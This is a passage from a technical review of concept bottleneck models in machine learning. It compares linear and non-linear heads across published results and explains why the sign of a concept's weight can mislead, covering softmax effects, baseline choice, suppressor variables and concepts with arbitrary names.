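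*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear head on selected concepts with a two-layer network on the same frozen backbone, a variant of CLIP. The two-layer network, which the paper calls the teacher, also guides the choice of concepts.

The method starts with a sparse autoencoder of 8,192 units. Each round finds the images on which the linear head differs most from the teacher, and the regions of those images that influence the teacher but not the head. Units active in those regions become candidates. The method adds the candidate that best accounts for the remaining difference to the concept list, then retrains the head. The rounds end when the head is close enough to the teacher or stops improving.

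| Dataset | Concepts selected | Accuracy relative to the teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 varied classes) | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 (10 breeds) | 37 | -1.8 |
| Machines-15 (15 kinds of machine) | 110 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (20 animals and machines) | 76 | -0.3 |
| Flowers-102 (102 species) | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (7 kinds of skin lesion) | 447 | -2.2 |

Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, averaged over three runs. On average, the bottleneck uses 145 concepts and scores 0.4 points below the teacher. A linear head on all the active units of the autoencoder needs 16 to 60 times as many concepts on five of the six datasets. On the skin lesions, it uses twice as many and is no more accurate.

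These are good results for a linear head, but the two networks receive slightly different information. The teacher receives the average of the features over all patches of the image. Each concept score is the unit's highest value on any single patch, so it can reflect a small detail that the average blurs. This may explain why the bottleneck is more accurate than its teacher on the flowers. The scores are also non-linear in the features, because a sparse autoencoder computes the unit's values and the score is their maximum.

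*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by changing only the head. One network has a sparse linear head, and the other combines many small decision trees, which can respond to concepts non-linearly. With the same concept list and about ten concepts per class, both reach a balanced accuracy of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, but their explanations differ. For the class "frog", the linear head gave positive weights to several irrelevant concepts, including "ratline" and "horse's foot", while the trees selected only one irrelevant concept.

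A non-linear step could also go earlier, between the features and the concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues tried zero, one, two, three and five hidden layers there, with the other settings fixed. Adding layers gave equal or lower accuracy. They read this as support for the view that neural networks often encode human concepts linearly.

The result applies to backbones already fine-tuned on each dataset, so it is weaker evidence about general-purpose features. The deeper versions were also at a disadvantage because they ran with the settings that had worked best with no hidden layers. But the search that chose those settings had included some deeper versions, and zero hidden layers did best on every dataset. None of this tests the head, which is usually a single layer in these networks.

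### Star types from twelve measurements

A linear head did clearly worse in a study with no backbone. Yin (2026), in *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3*, sorted 18,000 stars whose brightness changes over time into six types. The concepts were twelve measured quantities from the Gaia space telescope's catalogue, such as a star's period, colour and amplitude, but one was missing for every star, which left eleven. Because the input was already a list of concepts, there was no concept layer to train, and the classifiers differed only in how they used the same numbers.

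| Classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, a combination of decision trees | 99.81 |
| SoftCBM, which turns each concept into four learned numbers | 99.12 |
| MLP, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units | 95.84 |
| HardCBM, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units | 94.41 |
| Logistic regression | 91.7 |
| HardCBM-Lin, with one linear layer | 90.67 |

HardCBM-Lin replaces the two hidden layers of HardCBM with a single linear layer from twelve concepts to six classes, which lowers accuracy by 3.7 points. Logistic regression computes the same kind of function as HardCBM-Lin but scores one point higher, so that difference must come from training. HardCBM, with its non-linear head, is 2.7 points more accurate than logistic regression, the better of the two linear classifiers.

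The 5.4-point gap between HardCBM and XGBoost must come from how the classifiers use the named quantities, since both receive the same ones and a bottleneck that copies its input removes no information. The MLP also receives these quantities and is four points behind XGBoost. SoftCBM supports this explanation because it starts from the same quantities and recovers almost the whole gap. Yin instead attributes the gap to forcing every prediction through named quantities.

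The loss of accuracy from a linear head is understandable here because no earlier network has transformed the data non-linearly. A linear head can only give each class a convex region of concept space, so any point between two members of a class is also assigned to that class. One of the six classes combines three kinds of pulsating star and may well not fit into such a region. HardCBM's most frequent confusion is between this class and a type of star with an overlapping range of periods.

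Some of the trees' lead may also come from gaps in the catalogue. For three of the six classes, the catalogue lacks the data needed for the concept of period reliability, so the program fills in the constant 5.0. A decision tree can easily isolate an exact value, while a linear head can only treat it as high or low. The same three classes also lack three concepts that describe the shape of the light curve. When Yin randomised the pattern of filled-in values for those concepts, overall accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

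Yin also trained a network that computes the concepts from each star's recorded brightness over time, with the same non-linear head as HardCBM. It reached 92.9 per cent accuracy on a smaller set of 2,500 stars, although it did not get every concept right. Its concept scores followed the true colour and period well, but hardly followed one of the quantities that describe the shape of the light curve.

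### Pain in the faces of sheep

In a veterinary study, the bottleneck performed worse than a network without concepts, and its concept accuracy looked worse than it was. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, graded pain in photographs of sheep as absent, moderate or severe. Their bottleneck scores eight visible states, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed", and passes the scores to a linear head. The comparison network has the same ResNet-18 encoder and training procedure but no concepts. The study retrained most of the encoder in both networks, so the comparison network is close to a fully trained black box.

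Of the 484 photographs, 334 show no pain, so a model that always answers "no pain" is right 69 per cent of the time. The main measure is therefore Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The bottleneck reached a kappa of 0.524 and an accuracy of 80.4 per cent, compared with 0.609 and 83.1 per cent for the rival model. Between the five test folds, kappa varied by 0.077 for the bottleneck and 0.046 for the rival, and only 24 photographs show severe pain, so the size of the difference between the models is uncertain.

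Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán expected a loss from basing a three-way decision on eight numbers. Having only eight numbers cannot by itself explain a loss, since two freely chosen scores are enough for any linear classifier with three classes. The concept labels do not seem to explain it either, because kappa stayed the same without them, although concept accuracy fell from 0.801 to 0.109.

The way the scores are computed is a more likely cause. Each score measures how closely a part of the face matches CLIP's fixed encoding of a phrase, relative to the other phrases for that part. If a sheep has two visible ears, only the higher score for each ear state is used. Signs of pain that match none of the phrases cannot directly affect the prediction.

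The bottleneck's concept accuracy of 0.801 is below the 0.869 that always guessing the most common state for each part of the face would achieve. Those states make up 86 to 89 per cent of the labels for their parts, and a model that also predicts rare states will get some of the common ones wrong. The bottleneck scores higher than the constant guess on balanced recall, which is the share of cases found for each state, averaged across states (0.563 against 0.429). It found 52.5 per cent of rotated ears, which make up only 9.1 per cent of the labelled ears, and 58.7 per cent of partly closed eyes.

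The network scored poorly on the nose even by this measure, recognising the most common nose shape in only 24.3 per cent of cases. The most clinically important shape occurs only once in the collection, and the network missed it.

### When accuracy survives

In these comparisons, linear heads lose little accuracy when the backbone already separates the classes well, the concept layer has many suitable directions available, and the head receives continuous scores.

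The concepts have to suit the backbone as well as the task. In *Concepts from Representations*, accuracy fell when the concepts came from a different image encoder than the features. Results there were weakest on skin lesions, for which general-purpose models are of little use. Stammer and colleagues also had their weakest results on skin lesions, but they narrowed the gap considerably by fine-tuning the autoencoder on the lesion images, though the network then needed more concepts.

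More concepts help only if they cover the right directions. When Stammer and colleagues also tried adding units at random, they got 231 concepts on average instead of 145, but the gap to the teacher grew from 0.4 to 2.1 points. On the skin lesions, the two methods chose similar numbers of concepts, 428 and 447, but random selection was 11.7 points behind the teacher and guided selection only 2.2. *Concepts from Representations* likewise reports higher accuracy with concepts drawn from the images than with lists from a language model or a dictionary, using the same selection method for all three.

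Continuous scores preserve differences of degree that binary scores discard. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the label-free design as giving its head standardised continuous scores. When Stammer and colleagues used binary scores instead, their network needed more concepts on every dataset. In Kalampalikis and colleagues' network, rounding the scores to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy by 0.3 and 1.1 points on two versions of the clothing task, even though a side channel could make up for some of the loss.

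Merely squashing the scores can also reduce accuracy. In the joint bird network of Koh and colleagues, passing them through a sigmoid before the head raised the error from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent. They suspect that the sigmoid made training harder. However, it also made interventions on the concepts more effective. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* lists binary scores among the proposed remedies for leakage.

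## What the sign of a concept's weight does and does not say

Advocates of linear concept bottlenecks also claim that users can read the head directly, because a positive weight means that the concept raises the output and a negative weight means that it lowers it. This follows directly from linearity if "the output" means a logit and the other concept scores are held fixed. If either condition fails, the claim can be false.

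### One slope for every input

Write c_j for the score of concept j and w_aj for its weight in the row of class a. The logit of class a is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a constant,

y_a = w_a1 c_1 + w_a2 c_2 + ... + w_ak c_k + b_a

and its derivative with respect to one score is

∂y_a / ∂c_j = w_aj

No concept score appears on the right-hand side, so the slope is the same for every input and for a change of any size. If a linear head gives "bone spur" a weight of 2, raising that score by half a point adds 1 to the logit, whatever else the x-ray shows. Standardising the scores changes the size of the weight but not its sign. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this constant slope may be part of why people call linear models "glass-box" models.

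A non-linear head has no such constant. To detect winks from "left eye closed" (c1) and "right eye closed" (c2), for example, it could compute y = c1 + c2 - 2 ReLU(c1 + c2 - 1). Raising c1 from 0 to 1 then raises the output from 0 to 1 if the right eye is open, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the right eye is closed, so no single sign describes the concept's effect. A neural additive model is an intermediate case. The curve it learns for a concept may rise and then fall, but doesn't depend on the other concepts' scores.

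A linear head gives each concept a weight with a fixed sign, even when the direction of the concept's effect depends on other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares networks with linear heads on tasks that are either linear or non-linear in the concepts. In seven of nine model classes, the mismatch between a linear head and a non-linear task increased leakage, and strong concept supervision was generally not enough to compensate. Training had altered the concept scores to encode what the head couldn't express. In the winking example, the score for "left eye closed" might shift towards measuring "only the left eye closed", so its weight would still be positive but the score would no longer match its name.

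### Logits are not probabilities

Most classifiers report probabilities, which the softmax computes from all the logits together:

p_a = exp(y_a) / Σ_m exp(y_m)

The probabilities must add up to 1, so a class can lose probability even while its own logit rises. Differentiating gives

∂p_a / ∂c_j = p_a (w_aj - Σ_m p_m w_mj)

The sum is the average weight of concept j over all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. A concept raises the probability of a class only if its weight for that class is above this average. *ECSEL* (2026) presents a classifier built from explicit equations and derives the same rule for its class scores.

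Suppose a concept has weights 1, 3 and 0 for three classes A, B and C, whose probabilities are currently 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The probability-weighted average of the weights is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.1. The derivative of A's probability with respect to the concept is 0.3 × (1 - 2.1) = -0.33. The concept therefore lowers the probability of A despite its weight of +1 for that class, because it raises the logit of B more than the logit of A.

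The sign of this effect can differ from one input to the next. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the average weight is only 0.6, and the same weight of +1 now raises the probability of A. A positive weight is therefore the least reliable guide to whether a concept raises the probability of A when the network gives similar probabilities to A and a class with a larger weight on that concept. This is likely to happen with two bird species that share most of their markings, and such close predictions are also the ones people most want explained.

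In some cases the weights alone determine the direction of a concept's effect. Raising a concept score can never lower the probability of the class with the largest weight for that concept. With only two classes, the derivative of class A's probability with respect to the concept score is p_A p_B (w_A - w_B), so it has the same sign as w_A - w_B for every input. In a yes-or-no task with a single logit, the sign of the weight is the sign of the concept's effect on the probability of "yes".

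Statisticians have long known that in multinomial regression, which has the same formula as a linear head with a softmax, a positive coefficient for an outcome can accompany a lower probability of that outcome. Rodríguez, in *Interpreting Multinomial Logit Coefficients*, gives an example using data on young men who in 1987 were in school, at home or at work. With school as the reference outcome, the coefficient for being Black was +0.311 for work and +0.813 for home. The coefficient of 0.311 means only that the odds of being at work rather than in school were 37 per cent higher for Black men than for other men with the same education and experience. The model's average probability of working was about four percentage points lower for Black men, 72.8 per cent against 77.1.

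The sign of a single weight is also partly a matter of convention. Adding the same number to a concept's weights in every class adds the same amount to every logit, and the softmax ignores it. As *Fully Bayesian Logistic Regression with Hyper-Lasso Priors for High-dimensional Feature Selection* (2014) puts it, the data can identify only differences from a baseline class. Paolino (2020), in *Predicted Probabilities and Inference with Multinomial Logit*, likewise notes that the estimated coefficients vary with the researcher's choice of baseline. For the concept with weights 1, 3 and 0, all of the following heads make identical predictions:

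| How the spare constant is chosen | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class C is the baseline | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Class B is the baseline | -2 | 0 | -3 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | -0.33 | 1.67 | -1.33 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | 0 | 2 | -1 |

The weight for class A is positive, negative or zero depending on the row, but it is always 2 below the weight for B and 1 above the weight for C. The last two rows matter in practice because training often penalises large weights. Penalising their squares pushes a concept's weights towards an average of zero, and penalising their absolute values pushes them towards a median of zero.

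The weights of a very sparse head therefore have a fairly clear meaning. Oikarinen and colleagues use a penalty based almost entirely on the weights' absolute values. In their ImageNet network, the average concept has a non-zero weight for fewer than eight of the thousand classes, so a positive weight means that the concept favours the class over nearly all others. Only the few other classes with a positive weight for the concept can reverse its effect on the class's probability.

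The difference between any two classes' weights for a concept has neither problem. The log of the odds p_A / p_B equals y_A - y_B, so its slope in the concept's score is w_A - w_B for every input, and any constant added to both weights cancels. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, accordingly interprets each coefficient as a log odds ratio against the reference class.

Explanations that list contributions for one class at a time don't show this difference. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) gives such a list for a photograph of an electric ray that the network misclassified as a stingray. "Blue dotted ray skin" contributed +0.89 to the correct class, and "blue/green dots" contributed +0.59. Although both contributions are positive, the blue/green dots helped cause the mistake if they added more than 0.59 to the logit of "stingray".

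### The same concept in different company

The second condition is that the other scores stay where they are, and its meaning depends on what the other concepts are. In the toy network, c1 = z1 + z2 and c2 = z1 - z2, and the output is 2 c1 - c2 = z1 + 3 z2. Keep c1 exactly as it is, but replace c2 with a different concept, c2' = z1 + 2 z2. The same output is now

-c1 + 2 c2' = -(z1 + z2) + 2(z1 + 2 z2) = z1 + 3 z2

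The two networks give the same output for every input, and c1 is the same function of the features in both, but its weight is +2 in the first network and -1 in the second. For the input z1 = 3 and z2 = 1, c1 has a score of 4 in both networks, so it contributes +8 in the first and -4 in the second.

This happens because raising c1 by 1 with the other concept fixed requires different feature changes depending on what that other concept is. With c2 fixed, z1 and z2 must each rise by 0.5, which raises the output by 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. With c2' fixed, z1 must rise by 2 and z2 must fall by 1, which changes the output by 2 - 3 = -1.

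The data determine how natural each comparison is. Suppose z1 and z2 are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Then c1 and c2 are also uncorrelated, so c1 often rises while c2 stays fixed. But c1 and c2' have a correlation of 0.95, so inputs in which one rises without the other are rare. The weight of -1 describes those rare inputs. On typical inputs the scores rise together, and the head subtracts c1 to correct for the overcounting in c2'.

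Regression on correlated predictors follows the same logic. For two predictors and an outcome, all standardised, Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, give the coefficients as

β1 = (r_Y1 - r_Y2 r_12) / (1 - r_12²)
β2 = (r_Y2 - r_Y1 r_12) / (1 - r_12²)

where r_Y1 and r_Y2 are the correlations of each predictor with the outcome and r_12 is the correlation between the predictors. Keeping r_Y1 at 0.44 and r_12 at 0.60, and changing only the second predictor's correlation with the outcome, gives three quite different results:

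| r_Y2 | β1 | β2 | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 | redundancy |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | -0.26 | negative suppression |
| 0.00 | 0.69 | -0.41 | classical suppression |

In the middle row, the second predictor correlates positively with the outcome, yet its coefficient is negative. When both predictors correlate positively with the outcome, the weaker one gets a negative coefficient whenever r_12 is larger than the smaller of those two correlations divided by the larger, here 0.10 / 0.44 = 0.23. Nickerson and Brown describe redundancy, in which both coefficients keep the signs of their correlations, as the most common situation. They add that statisticians have done little work on suppression with more than two predictors, and every concept bottleneck of realistic size has more than two.

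Concept lists from language models are especially prone to this problem because they contain many near-synonyms. With the near-duplicates "striped" and "has stripes" from the earlier example, a head that uses the second feature gives them weights of -100 and +100. The head is correct, but anyone who reads the two weights separately will conclude that stripes count both for and against the class. A penalty on large weights discourages such pairs but doesn't make the remaining choice unique. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains sets of about equally accurate bottlenecks that rely on different concepts.

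### Concepts that only cancel noise

Classical suppression, the last row of the table, is the most difficult case for anyone interpreting weights, because the concept is unrelated to the outcome. Such a concept, called a suppressor variable, improves the prediction by removing noise from another predictor.

Wilming and colleagues give a minimal example. The target z is either 1 or -1. One feature measures it with noise, x1 = z + η, and the other contains only the noise, x2 = η. A model with weights 1 and -1 cancels the noise and recovers the target exactly, since x1 - x2 = z. It gives x2 as large a weight in magnitude as x1, although a model that uses x2 alone can do no better than chance.

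A concept bottleneck could easily contain such a pair. Suppose that the score for "dark plumage" rises with both the bird's pigment and shadow, and that another concept, "photographed in shade", measures only the shadow. To recognize a dark species, the best head subtracts some of the shade score from the plumage score. "Photographed in shade" then has a negative weight, even though this species is photographed in shade as often as any other. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example, in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the baseline for the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both.

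In their more general model, Wilming and colleagues let the noise in the two features have correlation ρ and standard deviations s1 and s2. The optimal weights then satisfy

w2 / w1 = -ρ s1 / s2

so the suppressor's sign is simply the opposite of the noise correlation and reflects nothing about the target. With the variances the paper uses in its plots (0.8 and 0.5), a correlation of 0.8 would make the suppressor's weight slightly larger than that of the informative feature.

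Other explanation methods rarely help. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Kindermans and colleagues showed that several popular methods, including gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, reduce to the weight vector when the model is linear. Wilming and colleagues find that two tests of importance, setting a weight to zero and shuffling a feature's values, also assign importance to the suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the same problem in common methods for explaining non-linear models.

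Whether this counts as a fault depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and by that standard any weight on a suppressor misleads. But the head uses the shade score and is less accurate without it, and anyone who wants to predict the effect of correcting that score needs the negative weight. Such examples refute the view that a weight describes how the concept and the class are associated in the data, but the weight still correctly describes the head. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* makes the broader claim that they refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret.

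To answer the question about data, Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 using the covariance between each feature and the model's output. This covariance is zero for the suppressor, as it should be. In the toy network, the covariance of c1 with the output is 4 whether its companion is c2 or c2', so its sign stays the same even when the sign of c1's weight changes.

A related approach looks for the direction in which the backbone writes a concept into the features. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, point out that it generally differs from the direction that reads the concept out. The rows of W_c are reading directions. They have to ignore everything else in the features, so they tilt away from the noise. The writing direction is where the features actually move when more of the concept is present, and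 Doumanoglou and colleagues estimate it, again following Haufe and others, as

s = cov(z, c_j) / var(c_j)

They then treat the network's response to a small step along s as the concept's causal effect on the prediction. For c1 in the toy network, s is (0.5, 0.5), and one step along it raises the output by 2 with either companion. In the version with c2', the step raises c1 by 1 and c2' by 1.5, so their contributions to the output change by -1 and +3.

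This figure is more stable than the weight because it includes how the other scores change. However, the formula assumes that the other features vary independently of the concept. If striped animals in the training photographs usually stand on grass, the estimated direction for "striped" will also partly represent grass.

### Where zero lies

The sign of a contribution depends on the score as well as the weight. In the electric ray example, "meadow" had a score of 0.64 and a weight of -0.28, which gives a contribution of -0.18. In many networks scores can also be negative, so a positive weight can give a negative contribution.

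When the head receives standardised scores, as in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* and the networks of Oikarinen and colleagues, typically about half of them are negative because they are centred on zero. Suppose a concept has an average score of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a weight of 2 on the standardised score. If an image scores 0.5, its standardised score is -0.5 and the concept contributes -1. The concept may well be visible in the image, but less clearly than usual.

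Without standardisation, the same head has a weight of 10 on the raw score, which gives a contribution of +5, and its constant is lower by 6. The logit is the same in both versions because the lower constant offsets the higher contribution. The weight also keeps its sign, but the sign of the contribution depends on where zero lies, so readers cannot interpret it without knowing what zero stands for. A contribution measures how far the image departs from the average training image if the scores are centred, and its distance from a zero that may correspond to no image at all if they are raw.

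A negative score multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive contribution, which explanations often display as "NOT" followed by the concept. *VLG-CBM* (2024) shows an example from LaBo, another concept bottleneck, for a photograph of a yellow bird. The largest contribution, +1.10, is about a third of the total and comes from the absence of a concept describing a bird "sometimes called the 'sea sparrow'" because of black and white plumage. The bird's yellow head, chest and belly contribute +0.95. The arithmetic is valid, but few people would give that absence as their main reason for recognising the bird.

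The way a head is trained affects how many negative contributions a user sees. In the examples in *VLG-CBM*, a network with a dense head produces them, while two networks with sparse heads do not. *VLG-CBM* suggests that a dense head also gives weight to irrelevant concepts, whereas a sparse head keeps mostly the concepts that support a class. If so, a list of only positive reasons partly reflects the sparsity penalty and doesn't show that the image contained no evidence against the class.

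A sigmoid between the concepts and the head can also change the sign of a concept's relevance. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) applies layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output into signed shares, to four versions of a concept bottleneck. In the saliency maps for the two versions with a sigmoid, only concepts that the network predicted as present had relevance, and it was always positive. In the two without one, concepts predicted as present mostly had negative relevance. A user who takes negative relevance to mean that a concept was evidence against the class would draw opposite conclusions from networks built for the same task.

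### Effects in the model and effects in the world

A concept's weight describes a causal effect within the head. If the concept's score changes and the other scores stay fixed, the logit changes by the weight times that change. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) states that the effects it measures are of this kind, from concept to output inside the model, and support no claim about the inputs.

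They worry that explanations often lack even this internal link. A classifier might report "has red plumage" for every cardinal when its predictions actually depend on "has crest". They train networks to meet several criteria meant to prevent this. One of them, independence, requires the effects of the separate concepts to add up to the total effect. A linear head satisfies it automatically, and its contributions would show whether plumage or crest moved the logit. Another, necessity, requires that replacing the representation of an absent concept with that of a present one leave the output unchanged. A linear head fails this test for every concept with a non-zero weight because any change in the concept's score changes the logit, which is also what makes interventions possible.

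The sign of a concept's weight doesn't show what changing the concept would do outside the model. A positive weight from "black wing" to a species of bird doesn't mean that painting a wing black would change the bird's species. Species influences wing color, and the head infers the species from the wing. This is fine for prediction, and most image classifiers work this way. Mistaking a weight for a causal effect is more tempting in medicine, where a concept may be a symptom, a cause or a treatment, and the weight looks the same in each case.

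A study of kidney-stone surgery, which Nickerson and Brown use as an example, shows how much the concept list matters. Surgeons treated 350 patients with open surgery and 350 with a less invasive procedure.

| Patients | Open surgery (% successful) | Less invasive procedure (% successful) |
|---|---|---|
| Large stones | 73 | 69 |
| Small stones | 93 | 87 |
| All | 78 | 83 |

Open surgery was more successful for both sizes of stone but less successful overall, because 263 of its patients had large stones, compared with 80 of those who had the less invasive procedure. A linear head whose only concept is "less invasive procedure" would learn a positive weight for success. Adding the concept "large stone" would make that weight negative. The negative sign is the better guide for a surgeon, because stone size affects both the choice of operation and the outcome.

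However, adding more concepts does not always bring a concept's weight closer to its causal effect. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) discusses birth weight and adult blood pressure, which have a weak negative correlation in many studies. If people who were heavy at birth tend to be heavy adults, and heavy adults tend to have higher blood pressure, then adding adult weight to the regression makes the coefficient of birth weight more negative. But because adult weight comes after birth, holding it fixed removes any effect that birth weight has through adult weight, so the new coefficient is not the total effect. The arithmetic resembles that of the kidney stones, and telling the two cases apart requires knowing what causes what, which a weight matrix doesn't show.

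As *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) notes, traditional concept bottlenecks predict each concept independently from the input. Intervening to correct one concept's score therefore leaves the others unchanged, even though changing one property in the world often changes others. If raising c1 by 1 causes c2 to rise by r, the total effect on a logit is w1 + r w2, which can have the opposite sign to w1. For example, if w1 = -1, w2 = 2 and r = 1, the direct effect is -1 and the total effect is +1.

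*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds these links into the network by arranging the concepts in a causal graph. Correcting one concept then also updates the concepts that depend on it, and their accuracy improves with fewer interventions than in networks without such links. But the weights are only as reliable for causal questions as the graph is. When the true graph is unknown, the experiments use the method's own graph to select interventions, so they are only a limited check on that graph.

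### Weights that change with the input

Some researchers regard the single global sign as a limitation and give it up. *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) describes a drug review that mentions side effects but adds that most other medications cause them too. A standard linear head gives "side effects" the same negative weight in every review and predicts a bad rating. The paper's network, LICEM, computes new weights for each text, gives "side effects" little weight in this one, and correctly predicts a good rating.

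LICEM starts from the features of a frozen language model. For each concept it computes a score and also an embedding, a longer list of numbers that describes how the concept appears in this text. One small network turns each embedding e_j into that concept's weights for all classes, and another turns all the embeddings together into the constants:

y_a = Σ_j w_aj(e_j) c_j + b_a(e_1, ..., e_k)

Training penalises large weights and constants to keep the equations short and to stop the constants from making up most of the logit. For one text, the user still sees a list of contributions that add up exactly to the logit. The sign of a weight still gives the correct direction for an intervention on that text, as long as the weights stay fixed. But users can't infer from it how the concept will affect the next text, because both the weights and the scores will be new.

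De Santis and colleagues tested LICEM on eight collections of texts. In one version, the language model answers yes or no for each concept, so LICEM and the standard linear head start from the same concept scores. A small non-linear network that uses the same features, without concepts, shows what accuracy is achievable on the task. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Classes | Concepts | Linear head | LICEM | No concepts |
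|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 3 | 4 | 82.71 | 89.56 | 88.80 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 4 | 84.95 | 88.44 | 86.92 |
| Drug reviews | 2 | 2 | 47.35 | 65.89 | 63.66 |
| Types of question | 50 | 6 | 45.67 | 80.00 | 86.33 |
| Banking queries | 77 | 4 | 7.88 | 89.29 | 91.81 |
| Requests to an assistant | 151 | 4 | 12.40 | 76.90 | 85.14 |

LICEM is more accurate than the standard linear head on every task. It is slightly more accurate than the network without concepts on all three kinds of review, but less accurate on the three tasks with many classes. The comparison with the linear head on the drug reviews is doubtful, because that head did worse than a coin toss on two classes, which suggests that its training went wrong. In the version trained on human concept labels, the linear head's accuracy also varied by seven to ten points between runs.

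The last two rows matter most. Four yes-or-no concepts have only 16 combinations, so a strict bottleneck can give at most 16 different answers, whatever fixed weights its linear head uses. The last task has 151 classes. LICEM gets 76.90 per cent right with the same four concepts, so most of the information about the class must come through its weights and constants, which depend on the whole text and so act as a side channel. For example, the concept "action request" applies equally to booking a flight and to setting an alarm. LICEM can tell them apart by giving the concept different weights, but the explanation would not show why the weights differ.

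De Santis and colleagues argue that their network relies more on the concept scores than on the embeddings. As evidence, they show that changing a score by hand strongly affects the prediction, on average at least as much as in a comparable network with embeddings. They measured this only on the three collections with human concept labels, where a few concepts nearly determine the answer, and the result doesn't extend to the banking queries or the assistant requests.

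LICEM also became more accurate when the researchers replaced predicted concepts with correct ones. When trained with human labels, it had a total accuracy gain on restaurant reviews, summed over increasing rates of correction, of 2.88, compared with 0.51 for the linear head. When the language model supplied the concepts, the gains were almost equal, at 3.03 for LICEM and 2.88 for the linear head. LICEM had an advantage in this test because its training included random corrections, which the paper mentions only for the networks with embeddings.

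In a survey of 46 people, nearly 80 per cent of the machine-learning experts found LICEM's explanations more plausible than those of a rule-based model. The survey did not include a linear head with fixed weights, so it is still unclear whether people understand a model better with one list of weights or with a new list for every text. A mixture of linear models, which Barbiero lists among the alternatives to a linear head, is a possible compromise. If the weights of its linear models are fixed, a user can check whether a concept's weight has the same sign in all of them.

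## Why meaningless concepts can score as well as meaningful ones

In a linear concept bottleneck, the head can compensate for almost any set of concept rows, so units with nonsense names can predict as well as units with sensible ones. High task accuracy therefore doesn't show that a unit named "bone spurs" measures bone spurs, which a user has to assume when reading its weight as evidence about them.

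### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The concept layer and the head act as one matrix, W_F W_c. Apart from the constants, the logits depend on nothing else in the two layers.
2. If the concept layer has rank d, some matrix W_c⁺ turns the scores back into the features exactly, so W_c⁺ W_c is the identity.
3. The names appear in neither matrix. They matter only during training, when they set the targets for the rows of W_c.

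If the concept layer W_c has rank d, then for any linear probe with weights W, the head W_F = W W_c⁺ gives W_F W_c z = W z, so the bottleneck makes the same predictions as the probe. The best accuracy a dense head can reach is therefore the same for all such layers, whatever their units measure.

In the toy network, the units c1 = z1 + z2 and c2 = z1 - z2 have weights 2 and -1, and the output is z1 + 3 z2. Replace them with two arbitrary units and give these arbitrary names:

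"mortgage" = 2 z1 + z2
"Tuesday" = z1 + z2

To get the same output, their weights a and b must satisfy 2a + b = 1 (for z1) and a + b = 3 (for z2). The solution is a = -2 and b = 5:

-2(2 z1 + z2) + 5(z1 + z2) = z1 + 3 z2

For the input z1 = 3 and z2 = 1, the scores are 7 and 4, the contributions are -14 and +20, and the output is 6, as before. An explanation of this prediction would list "Tuesday" as strong evidence for the class and "mortgage" as strong evidence against it, and these names would be meaningless even though the arithmetic would be exact.

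The substitution fails only if one row is a multiple of the other, which almost never happens with rows drawn at random.

### How many random units are enough

Theorem 4.1 of *VLG-CBM* extends the argument to layers with fewer units than features. Let λ_max be the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most, and assume that they vary at least a little in every direction. Draw every entry of W_c independently from a standard normal distribution, with no training. Then take any linear function of the features, f(z) = w·z + b, such as one logit of a probe, and fit the best linear head to the k random scores. On average over the random draws, the squared error E(k) satisfies

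E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 - k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d
E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

where ‖w‖² is the squared length of the weight vector w.

The proof concerns only the weights, because the head can always match the constant b. A weighted sum of random scores is also a weighted sum of features, and its feature weights can be any vector in the span of the k random rows. The head can therefore reproduce the part of w in that span, but not the part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds at most λ_max times its squared length to the error. Normally distributed rows are equally likely to point in any direction, so on average the part of w in their span has a share k/d of w's squared length, and the perpendicular part has the remaining 1 - k/d. Once k reaches d, the rows span the whole space and the head can reproduce all of w.

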